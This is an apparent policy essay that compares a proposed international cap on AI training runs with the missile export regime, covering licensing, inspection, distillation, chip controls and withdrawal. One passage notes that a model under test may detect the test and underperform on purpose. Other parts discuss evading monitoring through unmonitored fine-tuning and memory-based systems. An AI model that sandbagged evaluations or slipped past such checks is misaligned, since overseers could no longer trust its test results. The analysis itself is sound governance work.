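The American export order of June 2026 showed how quickly users could lose access to AI models. The government issued the order days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, because it said it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to such models "critical infrastructure" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI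 models*). The Commerce Department later lifted the order but kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

The affected countries included close American allies. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* says the cutoff strengthened an existing wish for independence. Some 46 governments were already funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026. India had reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s, when it lost American satellite parts in a dispute over a rocket engine. A government that remembers the June 2026 cutoff may refuse an offer of access even if it has no interest in dangerous AI.

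*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to make sure organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model in reserve. It also recommends running models in domestic data centres where possible and negotiating with other governments for continued access. This advice would work better under a training limit. At present an open-weight model soon falls behind the best closed ones, but if nobody could train larger models, the reserve model would stay useful for much longer.

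A supplier could also place the service inside the customer's borders. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could approve a data centre whose chips had only slow connections. It could run a model but would be poorly suited to training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this promising but warns of many drawbacks. Developers might split a training run among several sites, and better methods would let them do more with less hardware. A government with its own inference centre and a copy of the weights would also be harder to cut off than a customer for satellite launches.

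The comparison with launches is flawed because an advanced AI model can help its users do AI research, whereas a satellite launch does not help the customer design a rocket. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher therefore discusses software that would check users' questions and the model's answers for forbidden research. Such checks would make the offer less attractive to a government that wanted private access, since it would have to accept foreign monitoring of its conversations with the model.

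### Licences for large training runs

Scher and colleagues' draft also allows exceptions to its ceiling, for example for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The agreement's technical body could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the norm for a certain kind of run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its director-general would have to consider the work safe, and either the United States or China could veto the exception.

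The American and Chinese inspectors who approve ordinary runs between the two thresholds would presumably also check a larger run. Because the code may use only approved methods, a developer could not do forbidden research in a small hidden laboratory and then apply the results in a large, legal data centre. The technical body can agree to minor changes in advance, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. To protect the developer's secrets, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and other governments get no access to the finished model unless its owner agrees.

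Belfield suggests that large training runs might eventually need advance approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. The developer would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do for their plants. A launch licence covers one launch, whereas an export licence can give the buyer technology to use for decades. A training licence would fall somewhere between them, because it would cover a single run but the run would produce a model that its owner could copy and modify indefinitely.

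The draft's rules on equipment sales are more like the missile regime's. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Even between members, sales of chip-making machines would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, because a country might join the agreement, build its factories and then leave. The missile regime's partners took a similar risk when they supplied launcher technology to new members.

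Licensing individual training runs is fairer in principle than trusting particular countries, since American and Chinese developers would also have to apply. But the American and Chinese governments would decide every case, and either could block a foreign model that threatened its own companies' business. Developing countries that call the missile regime a cartel would have a stronger case for calling this licensing system one.

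### A medical model above the limit

Suppose Brazil's health ministry wants to train a model to help doctors with diagnosis. It would read scans, patient records and medical research, and answer questions in Portuguese. The ministry plans a model with 100 billion parameters and five trillion tokens of training data, where a token is a short piece of text or an equivalent piece of an image. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token:

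6 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 5 × 10¹² tokens = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run is three times the limit, so the ministry needs an exception. A thousand H100 chips would complete it in about ten weeks.

Inspectors could check much of the application. They could confirm the size of the model and the amount of data, and monitor the data centre to see that the run did not exceed the approved total. They could also compare the code with the list of permitted methods, and read samples of the data to estimate how much of it was medical. A model that has to understand doctors' notes and explain its reasoning needs a lot of ordinary text, so most of the data might have nothing to do with medicine.

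It would be harder to prove that the ministry had trained the model on the data it showed inspectors. Researchers have proposed methods for checking this, but Scher says they are not yet ready for use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to identify the models, data and code a developer used and then test them. For the Brazilian model, testing would be the less reliable step.

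A test can show that the model has an ability, such as writing a working cyberattack, but a failed test does not show that the model lacks it. The inspectors may have prompted the model badly, the model may have detected the test and underperformed, or more training might bring the ability out. Scher concludes that setting an upper bound on what a model can do "is not currently feasible", and that test results can only indicate a need for further investigation. The inspectors could therefore report that they had found no dangerous general abilities, but they could not certify that the model had none.

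They would also have to consider what someone might do with the model later. Fine-tuning it would probably take less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the original training computation. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored could do that in about six weeks, so anyone who obtained the weights could try to repurpose the medical assistant without using monitored hardware.

Conditions on the data would help a little. Scher mentions a possible rule that would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. For the Brazilian model, 5% would still be 250 billion tokens of code. Inspectors could check the share of code, but they do not know what share would be safe.

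An application for a narrower model would be easier to judge. If the ministry wanted a system that outlined any tumour in a scan, inspectors could confirm that it had trained only on scans and could produce only outlines. Such a system could not write software or plan an attack, however large it was. A narrow model can still be dangerous within its own field, which is why Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. But the inspectors would at least know which danger to look for. They would have to rely mostly on their trust in Brazil to approve the ministry's general medical assistant.

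## Defection from a training limit

Inspectors could trust Brazil more easily if a mistake would do only limited harm. Most breaches of the missile regime did limited harm because each gave one country a certain number of missiles. The harm from breaching a training limit could spread much further, whether the breach came from a supplier outside the agreement, a member that reinterpreted the rules or a member that left.

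### One supplier for everyone

China sold Saudi Arabia several dozen missiles in the 1980s. It had to build and ship each one, and it no longer had the missiles it sold. The Spanish sailors who boarded a North Korean ship in 2002 could count the 15 Scuds on board. A buyer that wanted more missiles had to order more, which gave other governments further chances to find out and object.

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has them, and everyone who downloads them can pass on more copies. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it had run short of computing power. The company planned to publish the weights within days so that other organisations could run and modify the model on their own chips. A missile maker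 with more orders than it can fill cannot increase supply this way. Developers have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One country outside a training limit could therefore supply the whole world with models, including people in countries that observed the limit.

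Published weights are more like a missile than a missile factory. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full recipe for the training data. Recipients can use and adapt such a model but would struggle to train its successor. This is less of an obstacle than it was for missile buyers, because the original developer can publish the successor too.

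Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon Ergo. Hugging Face's survey puts the gap at two to five months, and Mozilla puts it at about four. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have private models that reach these scores before any public model does.

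If the United States and its allies accepted a training limit without China, Chinese developers could soon publish models stronger than any member was allowed to train. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With an agreement between the two countries but no enforcement elsewhere, catching up might take a couple of years. China's membership therefore matters much more to a training limit than to the missile regime, which has operated for almost forty years without China.

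### Learning from members' models

A developer outside the agreement could also distil a member's model by training its own model on the member's model's answers. Unlike a satellite launch, access to an AI model can therefore help a customer build a competing one.

The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models since late 2024 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, violating the American developers' terms of use. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made development much faster and cheaper. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew, a weaker charge than saying it ordered the distillation.

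Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so this could be true only of later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and the American export order interrupted access to it from 12 to 30 June. Moonshot would therefore have had about three weeks of public access before it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. If the accusation is right, a few weeks' access to a stronger model is enough to be useful, and a supplier may cut off a customer too late to prevent this.

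The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious use, share their findings with one another and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

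Under a training limit, distillation would mainly help outsiders catch up. Once they had matched the members' best models, they would have nothing better to copy and would have to make further progress themselves. The three-month gap may therefore overstate how fast outsiders would advance if the members stopped.

### Chips and rocket parts

Outsiders would need a lot of chips to train beyond the limit on their own, and the members of a training agreement would have more control over chips than the missile regime's founders had over rocket parts. In the 1980s many companies in a few industrialised countries sold the parts, while the Soviet Union sold complete missiles from outside the regime. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine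 needed to produce them. A state that has learned to build a rocket stage can keep building it, but AI chips have a useful life of only a few years, so a country without new supplies would fall behind.

A coalition led by the United States and China would still depend on Taiwan, whose status the two dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party. China also has its own chip industry, which it could rely on if it stayed out of the agreement or later left.

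Controls on new chip production would do little about chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so lengthy negotiations could make the limit harder to enforce.

A company can also rent chips that never enter its country. The missile regime never faced this problem, because rocket factories could not be rented remotely. In November 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule intended to stop companies from getting around restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant"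 computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales there to companies with American headquarters.

Barnett nevertheless recommends renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips, because this keeps the chips in a few large data centres that governments can find. The two policies are compatible only if the data centres' operators know who their customers are and what they are running.

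Sanctions are a weaker form of pressure. In the M-11 dispute, they won promises from China but also hurt American satellite makers. Scher and colleagues' draft begins with similar measures and ends, as a last resort, with cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Other members would have to agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Barnett admits that leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but argues that any leader worried enough to restrain AI at home would probably be willing to enforce the agreement abroad. Such willingness is more believable when the violator is a small country, because neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

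### Reinterpreting the limit

The United States loosened the missile rules by treating large drones as aircraft. The equivalent under a training limit would be to decide that some computation was not training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that uses learning or search to optimise a model's parameters. This definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a government could not exempt a large run by calling it an adjustment to an existing model.

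But it leaves out methods that do not change the parameters. Suppose a company keeps a model's parameters fixed but lets the model save lessons from its work in a memory that it consults later. The system might become much more capable, even though the company has arguably trained nothing. The company's government could argue that the drafters never meant to cover such a system, much as American officials argued that the missile rules were not meant for slow drones.

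Under the draft, members would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so a government could not defend a forbidden training run by citing its good intentions. An openly granted exception would be easier to defend, but either the United States or China could veto it. If the United States wanted a large run for a trusted ally, as it wanted exceptions for allies' missiles, China would probably demand one in return.

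Military projects are the most likely source of trouble. The draft covers them but allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Rivals would also see a secret military data centre as one of the most likely places to find a forbidden project.

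Under the missile regime, partners could complain about the British and French sale of cruise missiles to the United Arab Emirates but could not stop it. Objections would have more force under the draft, because an American or Chinese inspector could refuse to approve a declared training run before it began. Any member could also demand an explanation from another, and the other would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

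If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would both have to agree to any action, including an inspection of a suspected secret site. As written, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, while India or Britain would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. But if either country found that the other was cheating and would not stop, its strongest response would be to resume its own training, which would end the agreement.

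### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI, including heavier use of inference; the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of a model that can operate autonomously |
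| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips or new production; training across scattered sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the main distinction is sound. Governments can find hidden chips and change their minds about inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they opened missile sites to each other, but they cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model or make researchers forget a method. Missiles were easier in this respect. Argentina and Libya gave up missiles or parts that other governments could see and destroy, although their engineers kept what they had learned.

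Most of the political failures that let countries obtain missiles would be reversible on Barnett's scale. Under a training limit, however, a temporary political failure could have a permanent result. If a government refused inspections for a year and a company trained and published a dangerous model in that time, readmitting the inspectors would not undo the release.

Barnett also warns that nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do once trained. He concludes that governments should act early. His argument is strong for minor precautions, such as recording where chips are, but weaker for a full ban, because with the danger uncertain, a ban might give up the benefits of training without preventing any harm.

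### Leaving the agreement

A country can loosen its own rules on missile exports and remain a partner in the regime, as the United States has done. The regime's control list and meetings continue, and other partners may still refuse sales. If a member of an AI training agreement restarted its largest training runs, little of the limit would remain, so the terms of withdrawal matter more in such an agreement than in the missile regime.

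*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal and obliges a departing state to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment.

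Finke chose four months for the withdrawal clause in case a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

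Outsiders have prompted countries to abandon arms limits before. When the United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on missile defences in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the danger of attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea's progress also helped South Korea get its own missile limits lifted. A withdrawal clause may persuade nervous governments to join an agreement, but it also means that a single determined outsider could cause the agreement to collapse.

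Finke assumes that no member could switch off another's chips, so the great powers would keep to the agreement mainly out of concern for their reputations. The missile regime's record is only modestly reassuring on this point, since criticism did not stop the United States from relaxing its drone rules. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as a switch that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft. Without such methods, the draft's rule that a departing state must surrender its chips would bind small countries much more than large ones.

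Finke concedes that a fixed term also has a drawback, because developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the final years preparing to train much larger models. Conditions for raising the limit could also be manipulated. If members agreed to wait for a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an accident. Negotiators would have little precedent to work from. Finke examined eight arrangements on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what would have to be true for the whole agreement to end.

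### How much failure a limit could survive

The missile regime did some good even though some technology got through, because delay gave governments in Argentina and South Africa time to abandon their missile programs. But in a note to their draft, Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a large-scale nuclear war and say it must not happen "even once". That standard is demanding because the risk accumulates. If the chance of a disastrous breach is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

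| Yearly chance of a disastrous breach | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 30 years | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 100 years |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 20 years |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 5 years |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can estimate the true risk. If the risk were 5% a year, an agreement that had to last 30 years would probably fail. But it would delay disaster by 20 years on average, which would be a great success if researchers needed only ten years to learn how to build such systems safely.

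Scher and colleagues write that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, though it might not be enough. Companies have already trained dozens of models above the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one illegal run slightly above it would be unlikely to produce superintelligence. Members could survive some cheating if they discovered it early, but they could survive less as training methods improved.

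Delaying AI development is less useful if chips and better training methods accumulate in the meantime. A country that broke the limit after ten years might have many more chips and better methods than any developer has today, so it could advance faster. This is partly why the draft restricts research and lets the Executive Council cap chip production. The missile regime did not need such measures, because a delayed rocket programme did not usually become more dangerous when it resumed.

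The Missile Technology Control Regime has leaked from the start, so it is a poor model for anyone who thinks one breach of a training limit could be fatal. Someone who mainly fears that a rival will gain a military advantage can accept much more leakage, and may find export controls worthwhile even if they only slow the rival down.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists falls between these cases. If a closed model can find security flaws three months before open-weight models can, software companies can use that time to fix them. The same delay would be less useful against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a vaccine may take longer than three months to develop and distribute, and nobody could withdraw the model once its weights were public.
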